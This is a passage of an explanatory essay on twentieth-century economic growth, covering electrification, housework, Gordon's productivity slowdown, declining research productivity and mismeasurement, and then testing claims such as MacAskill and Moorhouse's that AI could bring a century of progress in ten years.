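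*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) challenges David more directly. It uses records of American industries by county from 1890 to 1940 to study how quickly electricity helped factories that could get it cheaply. In the early years, these were usually factories near hydroelectric plants, because sending power over long distances was expensive or impossible.

Fiszbein and colleagues tested whether the productivity gap between industries that used a lot of power and industries that used little grew more in counties near hydropower. This comparison helps separate the effect of cheap electricity from other ways a river might help business. The gap did grow more in those counties, and the effect was already visible around 1900. By 1920, being within 70 kilometres of a hydropower plant had raised the productivity of an industry that used a lot of power by about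 10% relative to one that used little.

When they ignored geography and compared only industries, they found the same long delay that David did. The effect of electricity therefore seems to have shown up late in the national figures largely because most factories couldn't buy it cheaply, and less because owners needed decades to learn how to use it. But they measured output per worker, which also rises when a firm buys more machinery. David and Wright used total factor productivity, which is meant to exclude that effect, so the two sets of results measure slightly different things.

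Damron's evidence comes from individual factories in North Carolina, including 714 cotton mills. In 1905 only 5% of the mills used electricity, and by 1926 83% did. He compared the same mill before and after it electrified, so that mills which had always been better run would not distort the result. Mills that electrified became more productive than those that did not, and extra machinery and energy explained rather little of the increase in output per worker. (A mill that got a better manager and new motors in the same year would still mislead him.)

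Damron also asked why some owners waited to electrify. Corporations were more likely to switch than partnerships or single owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant made switching more likely only within about 30 kilometres. Mills with steam engines switched more readily than mills with water wheels, whose owners had invested heavily in the wheels. Most of these obstacles have little to do with whether owners understood the technology.

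### What changed at home

Households, like factories, got more from electricity once they had bought equipment to use with it. Most homes first used electricity for light. Irons were an early success, and washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators followed over several decades.

These machines could save hours on a single task. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) describes a test that the federal Rural Electrification Administration ran in the 1940s. A farm wife took about four hours to wash a load of laundry by hand and 41 minutes with electric equipment. Ironing it took her four and a half hours with old-fashioned irons and an hour and three-quarters with an electric one.

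Surveys suggest that women's housework did not shrink as homes gained electricity. Joann Vanek, in *Time Spent in Housework* (1974), found that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the mid-1920s and about 55 in the 1960s, and that their time on laundry rose.

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argues that much of the labour saved by new household technology had been done by people other than the housewife. Before gas and electricity, men and boys had chopped wood and carried coal, daughters had helped in the kitchen, and many families who were far from rich had paid a servant or a laundress. As these helpers left for jobs and schools, the housewife did the remaining work alone. Standards also rose. People with washing machines changed their clothes and sheets more often, and families began to do washing at home that they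 had once sent to a commercial laundry.

According to Cowan, the gain was still very large, but families used it to get cleaner clothes, better meals and healthier children. She estimates that a housewife in 1950 could produce alone what would have taken a staff of three or four in 1850. Some of this gain came from running water, gas and factory-made goods rather than electricity. Official output figures leave out unpaid housework, so they would miss most of it.

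Valerie Ramey's *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), which counts women with paid jobs as well as housewives, gives a somewhat more hopeful picture. She estimates that the average working-age woman did about six hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve hours less by 2005. Men's housework rose by about thirteen hours over the century. Greenwood and his co-authors argue that appliances made it easier for married women to take jobs. Vanek's figures for full-time housewives can't show this, because women who took jobs were no longer counted. Still, Ramey finds that average housework per person across the whole population rose slightly. Appliances seem to have changed who did the work and how well they did it more than they changed the total.

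### The farm that changed in an evening

Private power companies had little reason to build a mile of line to reach two or three farms. Even people who wanted to electrify the countryside were unsure what farmers would do with the power. The University of Houston describes a 1926 book whose author suggested electric grindstones and milking machines but had no clear idea of the wider uses.

In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money at low interest, mainly to cooperatives that farmers set up to build their own power lines. About 13% of farm homes had electricity that year, and 78% had it fifteen years later.

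For many of these families, the greatest relief came from an electric pump. Robert Caro, in *The Path to Power* (1982), cites a federal study of farm families without running water. On average, they used 200 gallons a day from a source 253 feet from the house. Each year, pumping it by hand and carrying it indoors took the equivalent of 63 eight-hour days and about 1,750 miles of walking. Electricity changed life less for the many city families who had never had to do this work.

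Caro also describes the night in November 1939 when a cooperative switched on its lines in the Texas Hill Country. A mother coming home in the dark with her family saw their house glowing and thought it was on fire. Families who could afford a pump or a washing machine might get one within months.

National figures make the same events look gradual. Between 1935 and 1940, the share of farm homes with electricity rose by about four percentage points a year. Each year, roughly one farm family in 25 went from oil lamps to electric light in a single day, while most of the others noticed no change. On that first day, a family could not tell how much electricity would eventually do for them, just as factory owners could not tell from the saving in coal. An observer in 1900 who added up the value of the lamps and the coal saved would have had a fair estimate of what electricity was worth that year,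 but would have missed most of what people later did with it.

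## How much the century amounts to in numbers

The world produced about nineteen times as much in 2000 as in 1900. Population nearly quadrupled, from about 1.6 billion to 6.1 billion, and output per person rose almost fivefold. These are estimates by the economist Angus Maddison, who spent decades reconstructing national accounts for years before governments kept them. Researchers at the University of Groningen continue his work as the Maddison Project.

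The growth rates and doubling times here follow from Maddison's estimates:

| Period | World output (% a year) | Doubling time (years) | Output per person (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1950 | 2.0 | 35 | 1.0 | 67 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9 | 14.5 | 2.9 | 24 |
| 1973–2000 | 3.1 | 23 | 1.5 | 48 |
| 1900–2000 | 3.0 | 24 | 1.6 | 44 |

World output had its fastest sustained growth between 1950 and 1973. Even then, it took more than 12 years to double, compared with the four years in Christiano's test.

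Much of this record growth came from countries catching up with the United States. *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018) compares output per hour worked in different regions. From 1950 to 1970 it grew by 2.6% a year in the United States, 4.8% in Western Europe, and 6.7% in Japan and the four "tiger" economies of East Asia, where it doubled in less than eleven years. Gordon argues that Europe and East Asia grew faster because they were rebuilding after the war and adopting inventions, such as electrical machinery and the car, that Americans had already put to use between 1920 and 1950.

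Comparing output over such long periods is difficult. The Maddison Project's figures are in 2011 prices, adjusted for inflation and for differences in living costs between countries, as Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) explains. But nobody in 1900 could buy antibiotics or a flight. freerangestats.info's *Long term economic growth rates* (2026), which charts the project's figures for individual countries, calls price comparisons over so long a period "vexed".

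Life expectancy avoids the problem of prices. Worldwide, it roughly doubled, from about 32 years in 1900 to about 66 in 2000. *Off Its Pinnacle* (Gordon 2016) reports that in the United States it rose from 45 to 72 between 1870 and 1970, or about 2.7 years per decade. Between 1961 and 2015 it rose from 70.3 to 78.7, only 1.6 years per decade, while Japan gained 2.9 years per decade and reached 83.8. Medicine was still improving, so at least part of the American slowdown must have other causes. Gordon points to deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide, and to a widening gap between rich and poor.

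### Gordon's special century

Gordon thinks that the hundred years from 1870 to 1970 were unique. His figures for the United States begin in 1920 and show a slowdown in two steps:

| Growth, % a year | 1920–1970 | 1970–2006 | 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3.71 | 3.17 | 1.35 |
| Output per hour worked | 2.82 | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| Output per person | 2.46 | 1.75 | 0.35 |

He measured growth between years with similar unemployment to avoid comparing a boom with a slump. At the 1920–1970 rate, American output per person doubled in about 28 years. At the 2006–2016 rate, doubling would take almost two hundred years.

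Output growth depends on hours worked as well as technology. After 1970, women took paid jobs in large numbers and the baby-boom generation reached working age, which kept total output growing at over 3% a year even as growth in output per hour slowed. After 2006, the baby boomers began to retire and output growth fell again, more because of slower growth in hours worked than because of slower productivity growth. Output per hour is therefore a better measure of technical progress than total output, and total factor productivity is better still because it also removes the effect of extra capital.

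Growth in total factor productivity slowed even more sharply. An article on Gordon's book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, reposted on the blog Daily Quiddity (2016), gives his rates as 1.89% a year for 1920–1970 and 0.57% for 1970–1994. Growth then recovered to about 1% a year for a decade before falling to about 0.4%. The average from 1970 to 2014 was 0.64%, roughly a third of the 1920–1970 rate.

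Gordon's explanation is that the most important inventions arrived together in the late nineteenth century. Electricity and the internal combustion engine were the main two, alongside running water, chemicals and the foundations of modern medicine. Many of the changes they brought could happen only once, such as the move from farms to cities, or from freezing and sweltering houses to an even temperature all year. Travel sped up from the horse and the sailing ship to the Boeing 707 of 1958, but passengers fly little faster now.

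Schooling also rose quickly and then more slowly. The average American had 7.6 years of schooling in 1915, 12.5 in 1980 and 14.0 in 2016. Once nearly everyone finishes high school, that source of growth runs out.

Gordon thinks computers changed a narrower part of life. They transformed offices, where clerks had retyped documents and searched card catalogues, and he credits them with the faster growth between 1996 and 2006. By 2005 most offices had the flat screens, software and web connection they still had a decade later. Construction, transport, health care and education changed much less.

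Gordon's earlier paper, *U.S. Economic Growth Since 1870* (1999), points out that productivity also grew slowly in the late nineteenth century. So perhaps slow growth is normal, and economists should be trying to explain the fast decades in the middle rather than the slowdown that followed.

Some economists see the same history as a nearly straight line. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes American output per person as growing steadily at 2% a year through two world wars and the Great Depression, and Open Philanthropy's report on AI and growth took a similar view. This is easier to reconcile with Gordon's separate periods than it sounds, because the difference between 2.46% and 1.75% a year is hard to see on a chart that covers 150 years. Over a century, though, the first rate multiplies output per person by about 11 and the second by less than 6. Gordon's figure for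 his last period is less reliable, because the period lasts only ten years and includes the worst recession since the 1930s.

### Cowen's stagnation

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made a related argument in his book *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He thought Americans had grown rich on "low-hanging fruit": free land, the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, and many clever children who could now go to school for the first time. By the 1970s, he argued, they had used up most of it. His main evidence was the income of the typical family, which had grown much more slowly since about 1973 than before.

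That evidence depends on what counts as income. Gordon reports census figures in which the median household's income, after inflation, grew by 0.65% a year from 1970 to 2000 and then fell by 0.52% a year until 2014. But these figures leave out taxes and many benefits, such as employers' health insurance. When Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman allowed for both, the average income of the bottom 90% of adults grew by 1.26% a year from 1970 to 2000 and still grew after that, but by only 0.33% a year.

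Cowen and Gordon differ most about the future. Cowen expected new technology to bring back fast growth at some point. The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, written for Roots of Progress, points out that in the subtitle of his book, America gets sick but "will (eventually) feel better". Gordon forecast that from 2015 to 2040, output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year and the median person's disposable income by only 0.3%.

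### Does each advance take more research?

The slowdown is more puzzling because the world now employs far more researchers than it did in 1930. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity were constant, eighteen times as many researchers would produce growth eighteen times as fast. Testing this requires a count of researchers that is comparable over decades. One such count is spending on research and development divided by the average earnings of men with a college degree. This gives the number of such people the money could have hired, which is called the effective number of researchers.

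Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. That is growth of about 35% a year, compounded continuously, and they treat it as steady from 1971 to 2014. They added up the research spending of several dozen chip companies and equipment makers, and found that the effective number of researchers had risen 18-fold.

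If the industry's research effort in 1971 counts as one unit, that unit produced 35 percentage points of growth in the number of transistors on a chip that year. By 2014 the same growth took 18 units, so each produced about 1.9 points. At that rate, a team the size of the whole industry's in 1971 would have needed about 36 years to double the number of transistors on a 2014 chip. To keep doubling the number every two years, the industry had to double its research effort roughly every ten years.

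The factor depends on which spending counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions for the industry and got increases between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold increase, but in 1971 Intel was three years old and did less than 1% of the industry's research.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports falling research productivity in crop yields, in treatments for cancer and heart disease, and in most of the firms it covers. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, while the growth of total factor productivity fell by almost half. Research productivity, which is that growth divided by research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 41. Most of the fall comes from the rise in effort, so most of it would remain even if Gordon's slowdown turned out to be a statistical error.

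One objection is that the result depends on measuring progress in percentages. An essay in an OECD book gives the example of American corn. Research effort was roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. That is 1.5% growth on a yield of 100 bushels, but only 1% on 150. Bloom and colleagues would count this as a fall in research productivity, even though yields rose by the same amount each year. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Percentages are still the natural choice for a comparison with the twentieth century, because economists measure the century's growth in percentages too.

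A more serious objection is that growth can slow even when researchers have as many good ideas as ever. If seed companies bred better corn and farmers did not plant it, yields would stagnate, and the method would wrongly count this as a failure of breeding research. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to measure ideas separately from growth by following the patents of all American firms over 45 years. They found that average patents per unit of research had risen. Firms that increased their patenting also raised their output per worker, and this link was about as strong as ever. The part of firms' growth that patents did not explain had declined.

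Asterisk, discussing a 2025 version of the paper, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977, though the figures vary too much to be sure it rose at all. Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, since companies also take them out to ward off lawsuits, and American courts made software much easier to patent in the 1990s. Fort and colleagues therefore also counted *breakthrough* patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Firms produced about three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. Asterisk instead blames markets, citing evidence that less productive American firms have taken market share from more productive ones, so good ideas spread through the economy more slowly.

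*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) suggests another way to reconcile the two sets of findings. It studied American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that research raised a firm's own productivity more than it used to, but that new products also made rivals' products obsolete faster. A company can then earn a good return on its research while the economy gains rather little, because part of the company's gain replaces a rival's. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, linked to the paper with the label "one hypothesis", which seems about right. All these studies try to explain why more research has not brought faster growth, and none gives much reason to think that growth did not slow.

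### What the output figures miss

The figures may be wrong. Statisticians measure growth by dividing what people spend by a price index, so they understate growth if the index overstates inflation. New and better products make this mistake likely.

The classic study is William Nordhaus's *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). Nordhaus argued that people buy candles, lamp oil and electricity for light, so economists should track the price of light. He measured light in lumen-hours. A candle gives about 13 lumens, so it takes about 77 hours to produce 1,000 lumen-hours. For the older technologies he took some of the measurements himself, burning wood in a fireplace and sesame oil in a Roman lamp beside a light meter.

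In 1800, 1,000 lumen-hours of light from candles cost about 40 cents. In 1992, the same amount of light from a compact fluorescent bulb cost about an eighth of a cent, so the price had fallen by a factor of more than 300. Conventional price indexes for lighting rose three- to fivefold over the same period. The indexes therefore overstated the 1992 price of light, relative to 1800, by the product of these two factors, which Nordhaus put at between 900 and 1,600.

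The indexes went wrong mostly when people switched from one kind of lighting to another. Suppose lamp oil gives the same light as candles at a tenth of the cost. A statistician follows the price of candles until most people have changed to oil, then starts to follow the price of oil. The index includes later changes in the price of oil, but not the 90% saving from switching to it.

Nordhaus also calculated how long an average worker had to work for 1,000 lumen-hours of light, which avoids price indexes. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) charts the fall from more than five hours in 1800 to less than a second in 1992.

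Light is an extreme case. The error Nordhaus found comes to between 3.6 and 3.9% a year over 192 years. For consumer prices as a whole, an American commission on which Gordon served estimated in the 1990s that the official index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. Even an extra 1.1 points of growth a year would make output after a hundred years about three times larger than in the official figures.

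But an error of constant size cannot explain a slowdown, because it affects every period equally. Mismeasurement would have had to get worse around 1970, better in 1996 and worse again in 2006. Gordon finds this implausible because the methods changed little at those dates and mostly improved. He thinks the largest errors came before 1970. For example, the official index did not include cars until 1936, so it missed their early fall in price and rise in quality. Output figures also leave out the benefit of running water and indoor toilets beyond what people paid for them.

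If the error in output figures has grown recently, free digital services are the most likely source. A free search engine adds little to measured output beyond its advertising. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various services. The median answer for all search engines was about $17,500 a year. Economists call the value people get from a product above its price *consumer surplus*, and output figures have never included it.

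Gordon cites the economist Chad Syverson's survey of attempts to add this surplus to growth. American output per hour grew by 2.38% a year from 1996 to 2006 and 0.93% from 2006 to 2016, a drop of 1.45 percentage points. Most of the estimates in the survey would explain less than 0.1 points of such a drop, and the largest would explain 0.6 points, or about two-fifths. However, Byrne and colleagues found that errors in computer equipment prices mattered less after 2004, and correcting them makes the slowdown 0.3 points larger. If both the largest estimate and this correction are right, mismeasurement explains about a fifth of the slowdown.

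A fair comparison would also include the consumer surplus from older inventions, but nobody has a good estimate of that. Someone who would want $17,500 to give up search engines for a year would presumably want much more to give up running water or electric light.

Health is probably the largest omission. Statisticians record what people spend on medicine but hardly measure whether it helps them live longer. In *The Health of Nations* (2002), Nordhaus estimated that Americans' longer lives were worth about as much to them as all the century's measured growth in other goods and services. Counting this would make the twentieth century a much larger unit. It would also strengthen Gordon's case, since he points out that infant mortality in the United States fell from 22% in 1890 to below 1% by 2000, with most of the drop before 1950.

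Laboratory biology has advanced very quickly since 1970. Sequencing a person's genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 twenty years later, a faster fall than Moore's law would have produced. The effect on life expectancy has been much smaller so far. Gordon adds that new drugs have become more expensive to develop and most treat fairly rare conditions, while the most prescribed drugs for common conditions are decades old. If genome sequencing leads to widely used treatments, today's figures will have left out the early part of an important change.

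### How large a century is

Gordon's rates for the United States, compounded over a hundred years, show how much the size of a century depends on the pace:

| Multiplied in a century | At the 1920–1970 pace | At the pace since 1970 | At the average pace since 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour worked | 16 times | 4.8 times | 9.3 times |
| Output per person | 11 times | 4.2 times | 8.1 times |
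| Total factor productivity | 6.5 times | 1.9 times | 3.7 times |

For output per hour, the first figure is 2.82% annual growth compounded over a hundred years. The second uses the average rate from 1970 to 2016, about 1.58%. The series end between 2014 and 2016. MacAskill and Moorhouse's unit is closest to the last column.

A century at the earlier pace is worth about 177 years at the later one by output per hour, and about 290 years by total factor productivity. Correcting for mismeasurement does not remove the difference. If Syverson's most generous estimate, 0.6 percentage points, were added to every year's growth since 1970, a century at the later pace would multiply output per hour by 8.6 instead of 4.8, still only about half of the 16 at the earlier pace. This correction is far too generous, because hardly anyone used the internet in the first half of the period since 1970.

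Gordon made a similar calculation in 2018 in reply to the economic historian Joel Mokyr. Mokyr had written that technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it had in the century and a half since the American Civil War. Gordon took the foreseeable future to be fifty years. Productivity had grown by about 2% a year since 1865, so achieving the same growth in a third of the time would require 6% a year, which he called "astounding".

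### Productivity since 2019

American productivity has since grown faster than Gordon expected. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in non-farm businesses has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Gordon's forecast of 1.2% was for the whole economy, including government, where measured productivity hardly grows, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of a full percentage point. His forecast is an average over a period with fourteen years left, so it could still prove right.

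The improvement in total factor productivity is smaller. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), it grew by 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6% from 2007 to 2019. At 1.0% a year, it would grow 2.7-fold in a century, compared with 6.5-fold at the 1920–1970 pace.

The pandemic makes these averages hard to interpret. The yearly figures in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) are 3.9% for 2021, −1.1% for 2022, 1.6% for 2023, 1.5% for 2024 and 0.8% for 2025. The average from 2022 to 2025 is 0.7% a year, hardly better than before the pandemic, but leaving out 2022 raises it to 1.3%.

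The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) notes that economists have been discussing a possible productivity revival for several quarters. The last revival began in the mid-1990s and lasted about ten years. The newest numbers are the least reliable. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put second-quarter growth in output per hour at an annual rate of 1.4%, and by November it had revised this to 2.1%.

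## The claim that AI could bring a century of progress in ten years

Writers were predicting that centuries of progress would happen in much less time long before AI could do any research. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of 2000. He believed that the pace of technological change doubles every ten years. By that rule, the decade to 2010 counts as 20 years of progress, the next as 40, and the last of the century as 10,240, and the ten decades together come to 20,460 years.

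At the pace of progress in 2000, the 1990s count as ten years, the 1980s as five and the 1970s as two and a half. If each earlier decade also counts for half as much as the next, the whole twentieth century comes to about 20 years. Kurzweil uses this figure in *Reinventing humanity* but gives 25 in Edge's *The Singularity*. He expected the world to make as much progress as in the whole twentieth century by 2014, and the same amount again in the following seven years.

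Economists' figures show no sign that the pace of progress is doubling every decade. According to Gordon, American productivity was growing more slowly by 2014 than at almost any time since 1920. Kurzweil was counting technological paradigm shifts rather than output, but there is no agreed way to count them. If the pace did double every decade, the first ten years to contain a century of progress at the pace of 2000 would begin around 2028.

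Kurzweil extrapolated from a trend, but more recent writers argue that progress would speed up because AI would do the work of researchers. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that huge numbers of AI systems could soon work on improving AI and make ten years of progress in algorithms within a year. Very rapid growth in AI capability once AI does much of the work of improving AI is called an *intelligence explosion*. He expected the resulting systems to move on to the rest of science and engineering and do a century's worth of research within years.

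Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a narrower prediction in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes him as expecting AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He expected this progress to include treatments for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers.

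Part of Amodei's case is that a tiny number of researchers make most of the major discoveries in biology, and often make more than one. He takes this as a sign that discovery depends on skill, so many skilled AIs doing research would make many more discoveries. *From Machines of Loving Grace*, a page of notes on his essay, calls this "a powerfully compelling argument". But successful scientists also get more money and better laboratories, which might explain some of the pattern.

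*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, makes the broadest of the recent claims, covering new technologies, feats of engineering, scientific discoveries and other intellectual advances.

### The compressed calendar

The imaginary decade in their paper follows a simple rule. An event in year *Y* moves to

1925 + (*Y* − 1925) / 10

with the date written as a decimal. The Moon landing of 20 July 1969 is 1969.55, or 44.55 years after the start of 1925. A tenth of that is about 4.45 years, so the landing moves to the middle of June 1929. The first atomic test, on 16 July 1945, moves to about 20 January 1927.

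| Event | Real date | Compressed date |
|---|---|---|
| Lindbergh's flight to Paris | May 1927 | March 1925 |
| First nonstop flight across the Pacific | October 1931 | September 1925 |
| Discovery of nuclear fission | December 1938 | May 1926 |
| First atomic test | July 1945 | January 1927 |
| Structure of DNA | April 1953 | October 1927 |
| Sputnik 1 | October 1957 | April 1928 |
| Cuban missile crisis | October 1962 | October 1928 |
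| Moon landing | July 1969 | June 1929 |
| iPhone | June 2007 | about 1 April 1933 |

If the events of the twentieth century were compressed into ten years, the Second World War would last about seven months. Physicists would go from discovering fission to testing a bomb in about 240 days, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round to 200. The number of transistors on a chip would double every ten weeks instead of every two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this compressed timeline mainly to argue that people would have too little time to make decisions. For example, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days.

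The rule also applies to the spread of technology, where it is harder to believe. The share of American farm homes with electricity rose from 10% in 1930 to 78% in 1950. On the compressed calendar, this rise takes two years, from July 1925 to July 1927, so crews would have to put up poles and wires ten times as fast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most. They expect a smaller speed-up in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics. The calendar therefore illustrates the average speed of progress they expect, not the mix of inventions.

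### A century of output in ten years

Fitting a century of economic growth into a decade would require ten years' growth in each year. At 2% a year, output grows by a factor of 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.219, in ten years, so each year of the decade would need growth of about 22%.

| Growth a year over a century | Output multiplied by | Growth a year if it takes ten years | Doubling time in those ten years |
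|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 10% | 7.0 years |
| 2% | 7.2 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 3% | 19 | 34% | 2.3 years |

World output grew by about 3% a year in the twentieth century, so repeating the century's growth in ten years would require growth of 34% a year. Nearly half of that growth came from a rising population, however, and the population can't grow that much in a decade. Output per person grew by 1.6% a year, and matching a century of that growth in ten years would require about 17% a year. For total output to grow faster than that, robots would have to do the work that the added population did in the twentieth century.

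MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast does not imply any of these growth rates, because an invention adds to output only when people use it. AI has so far added little to measured output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

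In their calculations, MacAskill and Moorhouse define a century of progress as total factor productivity growing at 1.25% a year for a hundred years, which multiplies it about 3.5 times. Achieving the same increase in a decade would take growth of about 13% a year. But total factor productivity is calculated from output, so inventions raise it only after businesses adopt them. MacAskill and Moorhouse take their numbers from a century in which invention and adoption both happened, and apply them to a decade in which adoption might lag far behind.

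### The argument from research effort

The case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rests on research effort, meaning the amount of thinking that goes into research. It has four premises:

- Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.
- AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year.
- AI will at some point contribute as much to research as all human researchers do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call *parity*.
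- A large enough increase in research effort will speed up technological progress about tenfold.

Few people dispute the claim about human researchers. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015, and it can't outgrow the population indefinitely.

The 25-fold figure comes from multiplying two trends. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, in March 2025. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together the trends would let companies run 25 times as many copies each year as the year before.

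MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts. If their number grew 25-fold each year, they would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers after about 17 months, and all living people after three and a half years.

They also describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, comparing growth of 2,400% a year with 4%. The ratio is smaller, though still enormous, when measured by doubling time. AI effort doubles every 11 weeks and human effort every 18 years, so AI effort doubles about 80 times as often.

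Shortages of electricity, chips, money or data could limit such growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before power became a barrier, probably within ten years. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI companies' spending can't grow faster than the economy forever, and that local opposition got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in AI algorithms is actually progress in data, some of which comes from one-off improvements such as better filtering.

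MacAskill and Moorhouse reply with a conservative scenario, in which AI reaches parity just as training runs stop growing:

| Growth in the ten years after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10-million-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10-million-fold | 100-trillion-fold |

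Even the conservative scenario has fivefold growth every year. It assumes that a gain in training efficiency cuts the cost of running a model by about the same factor. One cited estimate implies that halving the running cost takes a fourfold gain in training efficiency, which would reduce the scenario's growth over the decade from ten-million-fold to 100,000-fold.

The forecast of parity is much less certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse defined parity as the point at which AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. They thought this likely within twenty years and quite possible within ten. Their evidence came mostly from tests with clear questions and quick results. They acknowledged that real researchers have to choose between directions and may wait days for a result.

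The evidence since then has mostly strengthened MacAskill and Moorhouse's case. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that an AI model can complete. In early 2025 that length was doubling about every seven months, and they extrapolated that models would complete month-long tasks in three to six years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, puts the doubling time at about four months. It cites a model from early 2025 that could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and one from early 2026 that could complete twelve-hour tasks. If the faster trend continues, in 2027 models could complete tasks that take a person weeks.

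### How much research a century takes

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not assume that twice as much research brings twice as much progress. They use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

*S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology, and *α* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is below one because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If *λ* is 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. The exponent *β* represents the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured, and MacAskill and Moorhouse take its value, 2.4, from their work.

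With these values, research effort growing at 4% a year produces technology growing at 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year to offset the increasing difficulty, multiplying it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold, which they round to 600.

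Research effort would probably grow smoothly rather than jump, which raises the total increase needed. They estimate that it would have to grow by about 100% a year, or 1,000-fold over ten years, but solving their equation for smooth growth gives roughly 120% a year, or 2,700-fold. If *λ* is only 0.5, the lowest value they consider plausible, and *β* is adjusted to keep the historical growth rate, the increase needed rises to about 27,000-fold.

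Even this is less than the 100,000-fold growth that remains under the less generous assumption about running costs. The diminishing returns that economists have measured therefore do not defeat the argument. A better reason for doubt is that the measurements come from a period when research effort grew by about 4% a year, and nobody has observed what happens when it grows by 400%.

### Work that more thinking cannot speed up

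The equation treats research as pure thought, but researchers also build equipment, run experiments and wait. Suppose a project takes a hundred days, sixty spent thinking and forty waiting for experiments. If AI cut the thinking time to zero, the project would still take forty days, so it would go only two and a half times as fast. To finish in ten days, the researchers would also have to cut the waiting by three-quarters.

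Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, makes a general version of this argument about what he calls weak links. If a product requires many tasks, and doing more of one can't make up for a lack of another, the tasks that improve most slowly eventually determine how fast the whole improves. In a 2017 paper with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, he showed that a few such tasks can keep economic growth from exploding even when machines do nearly everything else.

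The compressed calendar allows less than four months between the start of the Manhattan Project and the dropping of an atomic bomb. Most of the project's money went on building and running the plants that made uranium and plutonium, and comparatively little on designing the weapon. Brilliant AI physicists could have shortened the design work and perhaps chosen a cheaper process, but someone would also have had to build the plants in a few weeks to meet that schedule.

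MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for experiments and equipment would slow progress, but they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. One reason they give is that the total depends on the average across all fields. They argue that enough progress in mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could amount to a century's worth, even if there were none in medicine or particle physics.

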